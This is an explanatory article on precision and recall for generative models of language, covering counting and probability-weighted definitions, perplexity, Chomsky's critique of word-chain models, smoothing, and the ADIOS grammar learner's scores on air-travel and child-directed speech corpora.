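# Precision and recall for generative models of language

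## What precision and recall mean for a model that produces language

A generative model of language is any device that produces utterances, such as a set of grammar rules, a table of which words tend to follow which, or the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. A model can leave out sentences that belong to the language, which linguists call undergeneration, or produce strings of words that don't belong, which they call overgeneration. Undergeneration lowers recall, the share of correct utterances that the model can produce, and overgeneration lowers precision, the share of what the model produces that is correct.

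The two terms come from information retrieval, where a good search returns all the relevant documents and only the relevant ones. Portelance and Jasbi recount in *On the Compatibility of Generative AI and Generative Linguistics* (2025) that Noam Chomsky defined a grammar similarly, as a device that generates all the grammatical sentences of a language and none of the ungrammatical ones. Linguists shorten this to "all and only", where "all" corresponds to recall and "only" to precision.

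### Counting strings

The simplest way to score a model is to count. A string is any finite sequence of words, sensible or not. Write $T$ for the set of strings that belong to the language and $G$ for the set that the model can produce. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|T \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|}.$$

The top of both fractions is the number of correct strings that the model can produce. Only the bottom differs.

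Suppose a language has ten words and every sentence is three words long. There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible strings, of which speakers accept exactly four. Model A produces all 1,000 strings equally often. Its recall is 4/4 = 1 because it produces all four accepted sentences, but its precision is only 4/1,000 = 0.004. Model B produces only one of the four accepted sentences, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/4 = 0.25.

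Both models are useless, but each has a perfect score on one measure. *An empirical generative framework for computational modeling of language acquisition* (Waterfall, Sandbank and colleagues, 2010) makes the same point about grammars that a program learns from transcripts of speech to children. A grammar that accepts every sequence of words has a recall of 1. A grammar that only lists the sentences of a corpus (a collection of text or transcribed speech) has a precision of 1, but it misses nearly all of the language.

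For this reason researchers often combine the two numbers into an F-score, usually the version called $F_1$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

$F_1$ is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. It is 0.008 for Model A and 0.4 for Model B, whereas the ordinary averages are 0.502 and 0.625. $F_1$ weights precision and recall equally, but their importance can depend on the task. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* that code generation needs precision most, because the code has to run, while open-ended creative work depends more on recall.

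Counting runs into trouble once the language is infinite, and real languages are, since they have no longest sentence. Both fractions become infinity over infinity, which has no defined value. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, replace the fractions with limits. For recall, they list the strings of the language in some order, work out the share of the first $n$ that the model covers, and follow that share as $n$ grows. For precision, they go through the model's outputs in the order it produces them and follow the share that belongs to the language. (If a share never settles down, they take the lowest value that it keeps coming back to.)

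Recall for an infinite language depends on the order in which its sentences are listed, so a recall figure needs to specify that order. For example, a language might consist of the sentences "ha", "ha ha", "ha ha ha" and so on, and a model might produce only those with an even number of words. If the sentences are listed from shortest to longest, recall is one half. If two even sentences are listed before each odd one, recall is two thirds, although the language and the model are the same.

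### Weighing strings by probability

Counting also leaves out how often a model produces each string. Model C, a third model of the ten-word language, puts 95% of its probability evenly on the four correct sentences and spreads the other 5% over the 996 wrong strings. It can produce all 1,000 strings, so its precision by counting is 0.004, the same as Model A's. Yet on average, 19 of every 20 strings it produces are correct sentences.

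The language has frequencies too. Speakers use some sentences all the time and others almost never, and Waterfall and colleagues describe a growing view in psycholinguistics that a grammar should reproduce this distribution as well as the bare list of sentences. So let $P(x)$ be the probability that a speaker's utterance is the string $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that the model's is. The support of a distribution is the set of strings to which it gives a probability above zero. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, took over the following definitions from research on image generators:

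$$\text{precision} = Q(\mathrm{Supp}(P)), \qquad \text{recall} = P(\mathrm{Supp}(Q)).$$

Precision is the chance that speakers could produce an utterance drawn from the model, and recall is the chance that the model could produce an utterance drawn from speakers. If speakers use the four sentences of the toy language equally often, the models score as follows.

| | Recall | Precision, counting strings | Precision, weighing by probability | $F_1$, counting | $F_1$, weighing |
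|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Model B | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Model C | 1 | 0.004 | 0.95 | 0.008 | 0.97 |

Recall is the same by both methods here only because speakers use the four sentences equally often. If Model B's one sentence made up 70% of everything speakers said, its weighted recall would be 0.7, while its recall by counting would stay at 0.25. Weighted recall depends more on common sentences and barely drops when a model misses a rare one, so a linguist interested in rare constructions may well prefer to count.

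### Why a neural model can produce anything

Formally, a language model is a probability distribution over finite strings. The probabilities should add up to 1, and *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) proves that they do for many popular families of model. In some pathological cases, part of the probability goes to sequences that never end.

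A language model computes a string's probability word by word, rather than storing a number for every string. It multiplies the probability of the first word by the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) works this out for "I want English food" with a model that was built from queries to a restaurant guide and looks back only one word. The probability that a query opens with "I" is 0.25. "Want" follows "I" with probability 0.33, "English" follows "want" with 0.0011, "food" follows "English" with 0.5, and the query ends after "food" with 0.68. The product is about 0.000031. To generate text, the model uses the same probabilities to draw a first word at random, then a second given the first, and so on until it draws the end marker.

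A neural model looks much further back, but it finishes each step in a way that has a large effect on recall. The network computes a score $z_k$ for every word $k$ in its vocabulary, positive or negative, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}.$$

An exponential is always positive, so every word gets some probability at every step. A string's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so every string gets some probability too. Some methods deliberately rule words out. Martins, Marinho and Martins (2020), in *Sparse Text Generation*, trained models with a different function, entmax, which can give a word exactly zero probability. Some sampling rules also cut unlikely words during generation.

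The support of an ordinary neural model is the set of all strings, and its recall by support is therefore 1. This holds even for an untrained model with random weights, so the number is uninformative. Precision by counting is no more useful, because almost all possible strings are nonsense and the model can produce every one of them.

Weighted precision still distinguishes between models, and small errors per word lower it quickly as texts get longer. If a model is perfect except that at every step it puts 1% of its probability on words that cannot come next, the probability that a 20-word sentence contains no errors is $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82. For a 100-word paragraph, it is about 0.37.

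### KL divergence and perplexity

The KL divergence measures how badly one distribution stands in for another:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. Its value depends heavily on the order of the distributions, as the toy language shows. With the speakers' distribution first, the divergence penalizes missing recall. Model A scores 5.5 nats, Model C scores 0.05, and Model B scores infinity because speakers use three sentences to which it gives no probability. With the model's distribution first, the divergence penalizes missing precision. Model B scores 1.4 nats, and Models A and C score infinity because both sometimes produce strings that speakers never use.

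Ordinary training minimises the KL divergence with the speakers' distribution first. For each word of real text, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, which goes to infinity as the probability goes to zero. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, argue that a model therefore does better in training if it keeps a little probability on every word, since any word might appear. They describe a neural model as a mixture of the true distribution and a small, nearly uniform component over the whole vocabulary. Model C has much the same shape.

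Perplexity is the same penalty in the form that researchers usually report. For a text of $N$ words that the model did not see in training, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = P_{\text{model}}(w_1 \dots w_N)^{-1/N},$$

and lower is better. One can read it as the number of equally likely words among which the model is, on average, choosing. On a text that uses the four correct sentences equally often, Model A has a perplexity of 10, the size of the vocabulary. A perfect model would get 1.59 and Model C gets 1.61. Model B has none, since one string of probability zero makes the probability of the whole text zero, and Jurafsky and Martin note that the formula then divides by zero.

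Model C's perplexity is almost perfect even though one in 20 of its outputs is wrong, and a model with much lower precision can still have a very good perplexity. If a model matches the speakers perfectly half of the time and produces rubbish the other half, it gives every correct sentence half the probability it should. This adds one bit to the log loss of each sentence, which raises perplexity by only about 3.5% for a sentence of 20 words. By contrast, a model that gives zero probability to even one sentence in the test text has infinite perplexity.

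### Samples, thresholds and approximations

Since support is useless for neural models, anyone who wants the two numbers has to get them some other way. Precision is the easier one. Draw a few hundred outputs, ask people or a program whether each is correct, and the share of correct ones estimates the weighted precision. This is roughly what Waterfall and colleagues do with a grammar: native speakers judge new sentences that the grammar has generated, preferably without knowing where they came from. For recall, they count how many unfamiliar sentences from real speech the grammar can parse. They leave out the training sentences on both sides, because a model can get those right by memory. (Precision and recall also name two quite different measures, which compare a single generated text with a single reference text, as BERTScore does, or the brackets in a sentence's parse tree with an expert's.)

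Parsing determines whether a grammar produces a string, but a neural model gives every string a probability above zero, so by the same test it produces every string. Counting a string as produced only if its probability is above some cut-off works in the toy language, where a cut-off of 0.01 leaves Model C with exactly the four correct sentences. It fails in a real language, partly because probabilities add up to at most 1. No more than 100 strings can have a probability of 0.01 or more, and no more than a million can have a probability of one in a million or more. Any cut-off above zero therefore excludes infinitely many correct sentences.

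Like length, an unusual message can make a grammatical sentence less probable than an ungrammatical one. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat a string's probability as depending on how likely anyone is to want to express its message and whether the string expresses it grammatically. They combined "the" or "a" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges" to make eight strings, three of them grammatical. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, assigned a lower probability to the correct "The moons emerge" than to the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon.

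They then pooled good and bad sentences from five English datasets and tested five scores built from word probabilities, including some that correct for length, on GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. They measured each score by the probability that a randomly chosen good sentence outscores a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. No score got above 0.75. The same models picked the right sentence about 80% of the time in minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one small point, only one of which is grammatical. The models' probabilities therefore do reflect grammatical differences, but a single cut-off for all sentences can't reliably separate good ones from bad.

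The remaining option is to ask how much probability the model gives a sentence compared with speakers. Verine and colleagues use a pair of formulas for this, with an adjustable number $\lambda$:

$$\text{precision}_\lambda = \sum_x \min(\lambda P(x), Q(x)), \qquad \text{recall}_\lambda = \sum_x \min(P(x), Q(x)/\lambda).$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.1, a sentence counts in full towards recall only if the model produces it at least a tenth as often as speakers do. Model A's recall drops from 1 to 0.04, Model B's stays at 0.25 and Model C's stays at 1, which matches intuition about them. With $\lambda$ at 10, an output counts in full towards precision unless the model produces it more than ten times as often as speakers do. Precision is then 0.004 for Model A, 1 for Model B and 0.95 for Model C. Varying $\lambda$ from zero to infinity traces a curve of trade-offs between precision and recall, with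 the definitions by support at its two ends.

Nobody knows $P(x)$ for an individual English sentence, so researchers have to approximate here as well. For instance, they can use a program to turn human and machine texts into points in a numerical space, then check whether the points lie close together.

### Grammatical, acceptable, true

All of this assumes that someone can tell which strings are correct, and "correct" has at least three senses in this field. A sentence is grammatical if the rules of the language allow it. It is acceptable if speakers judge it natural, which is a matter of degree and depends on meaning as well as form. A sentence can be grammatical without being acceptable, or acceptable without being grammatical. "The equator resents my toothbrush" breaks no rule but sounds odd, while many listeners don't notice the second "in" in "this ever-changing world in which we live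 in". Waterfall and colleagues deliberately set this distinction aside and rely on what native speakers accept. A sentence is true if it gets the facts right, which has little to do with whether it is grammatical or acceptable.

A model's precision depends on what counts as correct. Suppose a model produces "Canberra is the capital of Australia", "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and the sentence about the equator. Its precision is 1 if correct means grammatical, about 0.67 if it means acceptable, and about 0.33 if it means true.

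Recall changes meaning too. Nobody can list every true sentence, so researchers measure factual recall by counting how many entries the generated text covers from a fixed record, such as the temperature, wind, chance of rain and sky conditions in a weather report. Like Model B, a model can raise its factual precision on this test by making fewer claims. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), Grok 4.3 had the highest precision on one set of Portuguese texts but ranked last by $F_1$.

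## Word-chain models and the test of "all and only"

Chomsky used "all and only" to test kinds of grammar. The word chain, a model that generates each word based on the few words before it, was the first to fail. He presented this argument in *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956) and in the book *Syntactic Structures* (1957).

One test he suggests in the book is to check whether native speakers accept the sequences a grammar generates, which amounts to measuring precision. On recall, he argues that no collection of recorded sentences can stand in for the language, because the collection is finite and partly accidental, while speakers keep producing sentences nobody has used before.

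Chomsky doesn't need to classify every string in advance. Some strings are clearly sentences and others clearly aren't, and the simplest grammar that gets those right can decide the doubtful ones. Portelance and Jasbi place the "all and only" test at the lowest of Chomsky's three levels of adequacy. At the higher levels, a grammar should also assign each sentence the right structure, and a theory should explain how a child arrives at that grammar from the available evidence.

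### The agreement argument

Researchers also call a word chain an n-gram model or a Markov chain. Training one mostly involves counting. In the restaurant queries that Jurafsky and Martin use, "want" occurs 927 times and "to" comes next 608 times, so the probability of "to" after "want" is 0.66. A two-word chain predicts each word from the one before it, a three-word chain from the two before it, and so on. Longer chains predict better. When Jurafsky and Martin trained models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, perplexity (lower is better) on other text from the newspaper was 962 for a model that ignores the previous words, 170 for a two-word chain and 109 for a three-word chain.

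However long the window is, some dependencies are longer. Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, illustrates this in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011) with sentences like "I never, ever, ever, ever fiddle around with electrical equipment". The verb has to be "fiddle" after "I" and "fiddles" after "she", no matter how many times the speaker repeats "ever". Once the repetitions fill the window, the chain has nothing but "ever" to go on, so it gives "fiddles" the same probability $p$ whichever pronoun came first. If half of the sentences begin with "I" and half with "she", and one of the two verb forms always follows, the share with the right verb is

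$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}p = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

More training data can change $p$, but half of the chain's output is wrong whatever the value of $p$. If $p$ is zero, the chain also never produces the correct sentences with "she".

A slightly richer machine, with a set of internal states, handles these sentences. It enters one loop of "ever" after "I" and another after "she", so its state shows which pronoun came first however many times "ever" is repeated. Linguists call this a finite-state grammar. Charles Hockett had modelled speakers in much this way in 1955, and Chomsky's larger claim was that no finite-state grammar is adequate for English either. David Lightfoot explains in his *Introduction* to the second edition of the book that the text began as notes for undergraduates who had never encountered such machines, and that it was meant to show that even much richer systems fail.

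"If" needs a "then" and "either" needs an "or", and the sentence in between can contain its own "if" or "either". After $m$ such openings, the machine's state has to record whether each one was "if" or "either". There are $2^m$ possibilities, so the machine needs at least $2^m$ states, or 1,024 for ten levels, and no rule of English limits the number of levels. Nobody talks like this, and Chomsky admits that many of the sentences would sound strange. But he argues that any fixed limit would be arbitrary and that the resulting grammar would be too complex to be of much use.

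Chomsky concluded that a finite-state grammar producing all English sentences will also produce many non-sentences, and that one producing only English sentences will miss infinitely many. He had already made a stronger claim about word chains in 1956. As the window grows, he argued, a chain excludes more and more grammatical sentences as improbable but still lets in vast numbers of ungrammatical strings.

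### A two-word chain in numbers

A chain small enough to work out by hand makes both errors when trained on three sentences: "the dog barks", "the dogs bark" and "the dog near the dogs barks". Counting the word pairs gives these probabilities.

| Previous word | Next word |
|---|---|
| (start) | the: 1 |
| the | dog: 1/2, dogs: 1/2 |
| dog | barks: 1/2, near: 1/2 |
| dogs | bark: 1/2, barks: 1/2 |
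| near | the: 1 |
| bark or barks | (end): 1 |

The problem comes from the row for "dogs". In the last training sentence, "barks" follows "dogs" but agrees with its subject, "dog", four words earlier. The chain doesn't keep track of the subject, so it also produces "the dogs barks", with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

Call a string correct if its verb agrees with its first noun. After every "the", the chain has four equally likely options. It can finish with "dog barks", "dogs bark" or "dogs barks", or it can add "dog near the" and face the same four options again. If it finishes straight away, "dog barks" and "dogs bark" are correct. If it finishes later, the first noun must be "dog", so "dog barks" and "dogs barks" are correct. In both cases two of the four options complete a correct sentence. Adding up over the number $k$ of "near" phrases gives

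$$\text{precision} = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^k \times \tfrac{2}{4} = \frac{1/2}{1 - 1/4} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Exactly two thirds of the output, weighed by probability, is correct.

The chain can never produce "the dogs near the dog bark", because neither "dogs near" nor "dog bark" occurs in the training sentences. The language has $2^{k+1}$ correct sentences with $k$ "near" phrases, one for each choice of nouns, but the chain produces only two of them. It produces both three-word sentences, two of the four six-word sentences and two of the eight nine-word sentences. Its recall by counting, with sentences listed from shortest to longest, approaches zero as longer sentences are included.

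A longer window doesn't solve this. A three-word chain trained on the same sentences still has a precision of 2/3. A four-word chain reaches 1, but only because it reproduces the three training sentences exactly and generates no others. Similar copying happens with real text. Jurafsky and Martin drew sentences from a four-word chain trained on Shakespeare, and one of them, "It cannot be but so", comes straight from *King John*. After "It cannot be", the chain had only six possible continuations.

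### Smoothing

A zero in the chain's table means only that a pair is missing from the training text, and most possible pairs are missing even from long texts. Shakespeare used about 300,000 different word pairs out of the 844 million that his vocabulary allows. Most of the others are nonsense, but many are good English that he did not write.

Smoothing takes a little probability from the sequences that occurred and gives it to those that didn't. The simplest way is to add a number $a$ to every count:

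$$P(w \mid v) = \frac{C(v\,w) + a}{C(v) + aV}.$$

Here $C(v\,w)$ is the number of times $w$ follows $v$ in the training text, $C(v)$ is the number of times $v$ occurs, and $V$ is the number of things that can come next. In the small chain, $V$ is 7, counting the six words and the end marker.

| Added to every count | Recall, counting strings | Precision, weighing by probability | Probability of "the dogs near the dog bark" |
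|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.000005 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.000023 |

Adding any positive amount to the counts makes every correct sentence possible, but also every incorrect string, so smoothing raises recall and lowers precision. Adding 0.01 lowers precision by 8 percentage points. Adding 1 removes nearly all of it, because three sentences supply so few real counts that the added ones far outweigh them. The effect is smaller on a larger text, but still large. In Jurafsky and Martin's restaurant queries, adding 1 lowers the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26, and that of "food" after "Chinese" from 0.52 to 0.052. Practical systems use gentler smoothing methods.

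Precision can be close to zero even with a gentler method. Okanohara and Tsujii (2007), in *A Discriminative Language Model with Pseudo-Negative Samples*, built a smoothed three-word chain from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English. They mixed sentences sampled from the chain with real ones and asked a native speaker to mark each as correct or incorrect. The speaker accepted every real sentence and rejected all but one of the sampled ones. One sample ends "elements of decoration of this peanut-shaped to priorities tasks across both target countries".

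Most short stretches of the sampled text look like English, and the errors appear only over longer spans. The native speaker needed an average of 25 seconds per sentence. A simple classifier that used only three-word sequences distinguished real sentences from sampled ones with 51% accuracy, about the same as guessing. The best classifier tested, which could combine evidence from different parts of a sentence, reached 74%.

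### Colorless green ideas

Chomsky's best-known example against statistical models pairs the nonsensical but grammatical "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with its ungrammatical reversal, "furiously sleep ideas green colorless." He assumed that no part of either string had ever occurred in English, and concluded that any statistical model would rule out both on the same grounds. But speakers read the first with normal sentence intonation and the reversal as a list of unrelated words, and they find the first much easier to remember.

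The conclusion depends on unseen sequences getting a probability of zero. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, points out that this is true of raw counts but not of smoothed ones, and that a smoothing method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good had been in print since 1953. His own model is a two-word chain with an intermediate step. From the current word $x$ it moves to one of 16 classes $c$, and from the class to the next word $y$:

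$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x).$$

An algorithm works out the classes from newspaper text. The text doesn't have to contain the pair "colorless green", as long as words used like "colorless" tend to come before words used like "green". Classes also reduce the number of probabilities needed, from 100 million in a full table of word pairs to about 320,000 for a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

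Pereira's model makes Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times as probable as its reversal. Norvig got a ratio of about 10,000 from a cruder chain, with add-one smoothing and no classes, trained on books published from 1800 to 1954, before Chomsky's sentence could have appeared in print. *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues, 2018) gives a ratio of about 38 for three-word sequences.

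All three ratios contradict Chomsky's claim that a statistical model has to treat the two strings alike. They show very little about precision, because each compares only two of the strings that the model can produce. For example, with one added to every count, the small chain makes "the dog barks" 72 times as probable as "barks dog the", a higher ratio than 38, but 98.6% of its output is wrong.

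Sprouse and colleagues also ran a harder test on the same five words, which can be put in 120 orders. They showed people all 7,140 pairs of these orders, asked which was more acceptable, and used the chess rating system to turn the answers into a rating for each order. Three orders received higher ratings than Chomsky's own, among them "green colorless ideas sleep furiously". In comparisons of Chomsky's sentence with each of the other orders, a three-word chain ranked the pair differently from people 35% of the time. A recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of the whole sentence so far, did so 12% of the time.

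### Norvig's reply and the edge of "only"

Norvig accepts the agreement argument but says that it rules out only word chains, not probabilistic models in general. A finite-state model can keep track of the pronoun in the "ever" sentences. Probabilistic context-free grammars, which attach probabilities to rules that build phrases inside other phrases, can handle harder cases. He adds that an ordinary grammar is a probabilistic one in which every probability is 0 or 1, so a probabilistic model can express anything an ordinary grammar can.

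He is right about what such models can express. Whether a model that learns its probabilities from text learns the right ones is a separate question, and it is still open for large neural models. Hu and colleagues found that these models' probabilities are a poor guide to which unrelated sentences are grammatical. Chomsky was more cautious than his reputation suggests. In a footnote, he did not rule out a useful link between statistics and syntax, and said only that every proposal he knew of had obvious flaws.

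Norvig also objects to the idea that a language is a fixed set of sentences. Speakers are unsure about some strings, disagree about others and change their minds from one occasion to the next. Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb without an object, yet Norvig cites a written example with one, "It quaked her bowels." A yes-or-no grammar can exclude the sentence and lose recall, or let "quake" take an object and admit many strings that hardly anyone would accept. A probabilistic model can allow "quake" to take an object but give that use a low probability.

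The ratings that Sprouse and colleagues analysed are graded in this way. They cover 300 types of sentence from articles in a linguistics journal and 230 from a syntax textbook. The average ratings rise smoothly from worst to best, with no gap between the ungrammatical and grammatical sentences. Many syntacticians reply that the grammar itself is still yes-or-no, and that the gradation comes from other sources, such as how hard a sentence is to process or how plausible its meaning is. The textbook's yes-or-no labels do account for 75% of the variation in the ratings of its sentences, against about 28% for a three-word chain's scores. That comparison gives the textbook an advantage, because its author built the theory to fit those examples.

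If the line between grammatical and ungrammatical strings is not sharp, a precision figure depends on how strict the judge is. Speakers often make, and often miss, the agreement error in "The dog near the dogs bark" because the noun nearer the verb is plural. Strings with this error make up 1/12 of the small unsmoothed chain's output, so a judge who accepted them would put its precision at 3/4 instead of 2/3.

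## A hand-written grammar and a learned one, scored on the same corpus

Word-chain models can be learned from raw text but don't capture sentence structure well. Grammars that nest phrases inside phrases do, but people usually had to write them by hand or extract them from sentences that experts had already analysed. *Unsupervised learning of natural languages* (Solan, Horn and colleagues, 2005) describes ADIOS (automatic distillation of structure), a program that learns such a grammar from plain sentences. ADIOS was scored against an existing grammar on the same collection of air-travel enquiries. Recall was 40% for ADIOS and 45% for the other grammar. Precision, the share of generated sentences that were grammatical, was about 70% for ADIOS and under 1% for the other grammar.

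### How ADIOS finds patterns

ADIOS first turns its training text into a network. Every word is a point, and every sentence is a path from a begin marker through its words to an end marker. *Unsupervised language acquisition* (Horn, Solan and colleagues, 2004) illustrates this with "is that a cat?", "is that a dog?", "and is that a horse?" and "where is the dog?" The first three paths share "is that a", separate at the animal's name and meet again at the question mark.

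The program then looks for stretches that many paths share. Starting from one word, it works out at each step what share of the paths that have come this far continue to the next word. In another of Horn and colleagues' examples, eight paths go through point A. Four of them continue to B, three of those to C, all three to D and only one to E, which gives shares of 1/2, 3/4, 1 and 1/3. The shares rise while the paths stay together and drop when they separate, so the drop after D marks the possible end of a pattern. The program measures the drop as a ratio,

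$$\frac{P(E)}{P(D)} = \frac{1/3}{1} = \frac{1}{3},$$

and compares it with a preset cut-off, which was 0.6 in one of Solan and colleagues' experiments. Doing the same from right to left finds where the pattern begins. A statistical test then discards drops that could easily be chance, as this one could be with only three paths.

To find interchangeable words, the program slides a window a few words wide along each sentence and leaves one position open. "Cat", "dog" and "horse" all fit into "is that a … ?", so they form an equivalence class, a set of items that can replace one another in that pattern. The program then replaces the pattern with a single point and reroutes the sentences through it. It repeats this process until it finds no more patterns. Since each replaced phrase takes up one point, words that used to be far apart become neighbours, and a later round can connect them.

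In its context-sensitive setting, ADIOS treats words as interchangeable only within particular patterns, which protects precision. It can swap "Beth" and "Jim" in some patterns but not in one that must agree with "doesn't she?" A grammar that swapped them everywhere would attach "doesn't she?" to sentences about Jim.

To generate a sentence, the program picks a path and follows it from left to right, working through each pattern it reaches and choosing one member of each class. One pattern that it learned from an artificial language can generate 896 sentences, only eight of which were in the training text. The others include "That George is eager to read disturbs Joe".

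In this version a pattern can't contain itself, so ADIOS can only generate a finite number of sentences. Its recall on any infinite language is therefore zero in the limit. Sampling avoids this problem in the tests.

### The teacher and the learner

When the target language is artificial, a program can do all the scoring. The test has four steps.

1. A known grammar, the teacher, generates the training sentences.
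2. ADIOS, the learner, builds its own grammar from them.
3. The learner generates sentences. Precision is the share of these that the teacher accepts.
4. The teacher generates new sentences, none of them from the training set. Recall is the share of these that the learner accepts.

A grammar accepts a sentence only if it can generate exactly that sequence of words. The two shares therefore estimate the weighted precision and recall defined earlier, except that recall leaves out the training sentences. Common sentences are the most likely to appear in training, so the test sentences tend to be rarer, and recall comes out lower than it would for the whole language. Recall also depends on how often the teacher uses each rule. If the teacher uses a rule in one sentence out of a thousand, a learner that has missed the rule loses almost no recall.

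On a grammar with seven rules and 29 words, ADIOS reached 100% precision and 99% recall after 2,000 training sentences. It used 28 patterns and nine equivalence classes, whereas an earlier program had produced 3,000 to 4,000 rules for the same task. Horn and colleagues tested ten learners on a 50-rule grammar, with more uneven results.

| Training sentences | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
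| 1,600 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| 3,200 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| 6,400 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Precision did not improve steadily with more training data. The dip in the middle may be noise, because precision varied a lot between learners (±0.22 at 800 sentences).

ADIOS never undoes a step, so its grammar depends on the order of the training sentences. For larger grammars, Solan and colleagues therefore trained up to 150 learners on the same sentences in different orders. They averaged precision over the learners, but for recall they counted a sentence as covered if any learner accepted it. This can greatly raise recall without changing average precision. If each of ten learners independently accepted a random fifth of the teacher's sentences, the group's recall would be $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 0.89.

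The scoring is consistent if we treat the group as a single device that picks a learner at random for each sentence. That device can produce any sentence that any of its learners can, and its weighted precision is the average of theirs. But the scores describe 150 grammars together, and any one of them could have much lower recall.

### Two grammars for air-travel enquiries

ATIS-2 is a collection of 13,043 enquiries to an air-travel information system. Solan and colleagues trained ADIOS on 12,700 of them and measured recall on the other 343. There is no complete grammar of English to check sentences against, so eight people judged the acceptability of ADIOS's sentences and of real ones from the collection. The hand-written grammar used for comparison had 4,592 rules.

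| | Recall | Precision | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADIOS | 0.40 | about 0.70 | about 0.51 |
| ATIS grammar | 0.45 | below 0.01 | below 0.02 |

The gap in recall is about 17 of the 343 enquiries. Both figures are low partly because the test requires an exact match, so one unexpected word fails the whole sentence. A grammar with only an 8% chance of failing at each word would miss about 60% of 11-word sentences.

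The judges found real enquiries about as acceptable as ADIOS's sentences. A perfect model of the collection would therefore also have scored about 70%, and the judges' strictness probably accounts for much of the 30% shortfall. With only eight judges, it is also hard to know how much the figure would change with a different group. The ATIS grammar's result is too extreme for either problem to change the comparison.

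ADIOS also had the best perplexity on this collection, 11.5, against about 14 for smoothed three-word chains. Its grammar gives no probability to most of the unseen enquiries, so the score must also depend on some way of spreading probability to sentences outside the grammar.

### How a parsing grammar overgenerates

Solan and colleagues call the ATIS grammar hand-constructed, which is only partly right. People analysed a set of enquiries from a sister collection by hand, and the rules came from those analyses. Researchers used the grammar to compare the speed of parsers, programs that work out the structure of a given sentence. Three rules are enough to show why such a grammar generates so badly:

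- S → show NP
- NP → Det N
- NP → NP from NP

S stands for a sentence and NP for a noun phrase. Det can be "a" or "these", and N can be "flight", "flights", "city" or "cities". The rules give the right structure for "show these flights from a city". They also allow "show a flights from these city", which does no harm in a parser because almost nobody types it.

When the same rules generate sentences, many are ungrammatical. The second rule chooses a determiner and a noun independently, and only half of the combinations agree in number. If all words are equally likely, half of the sentences with one noun phrase are correct, an eighth of those with three, and fewer than 1% of those with seven. The ATIS grammar can make many other kinds of error. If each word has a one-in-three chance of being wrong, precision on 11-word sentences is about 1%.

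Splitting the second rule into a singular and a plural version fixes the agreement errors without losing any correct sentences. But each such distinction can double the number of versions of a rule, so ten independent ones would produce 1,024. For a parser, the main benefit of these distinctions is fewer wrong analyses to choose from. The ATIS grammar produced an average of 940 analyses per test sentence.

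Precision also depends on how a program samples the rules. The ATIS grammar lists its rules without probabilities, so a program that picks uniformly will use a rule the analysts needed for one odd enquiry as often as one they needed constantly. Probabilities estimated from the analysed enquiries would probably raise precision, though the agreement errors would remain. Manning and Carpenter noted obvious overgeneration and undergeneration in the grammar they derived from the Penn Treebank, a much larger collection of analysed text.

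### Speech to children

Brodsky, Waterfall and Edelman (*Characterizing Motherese*, 2007) trained ADIOS on about 300,000 English sentences from CHILDES, an archive of conversations with young children. Its recall was 0.50 on 500 held-out sentences. Its precision was 0.63, based on hand judgments of 1,000 generated sentences, 100 from each of ten learners. Sentences judged good included "It didn't make any noise", and those judged bad included "Out jump the tomato" and "I doesn't notice it if that's in your eye."

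The recall of 0.50 pools 30 learners. On two small Mandarin collections, a single learner had recalls of 0.31 and 0.32, which Brodsky and colleagues call comparable to the English result, so pooling may account for much of the 0.50. Five native speakers in their study rated real Mandarin sentences at 0.93 and new ones from ADIOS at 0.54, a clear gap, whereas the ATIS-2 judges had seen no difference.

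Waterfall and colleagues built a simpler program, ConText, that starts from a list of its 203,405 different training sentences. It describes each word or phrase by the two words on either side of it and treats two phrases as interchangeable if the difference between their descriptions is within a threshold, $D$. For example, it puts "eat" and "drink" in one class and "warm", "hot" and "cold" in another. Raising $D$ increases recall and lowers precision. Waterfall and colleagues tried values from 0.3 to 0.7 and chose 0.65, the highest at which more than half of 100 generated sentences seemed acceptable.

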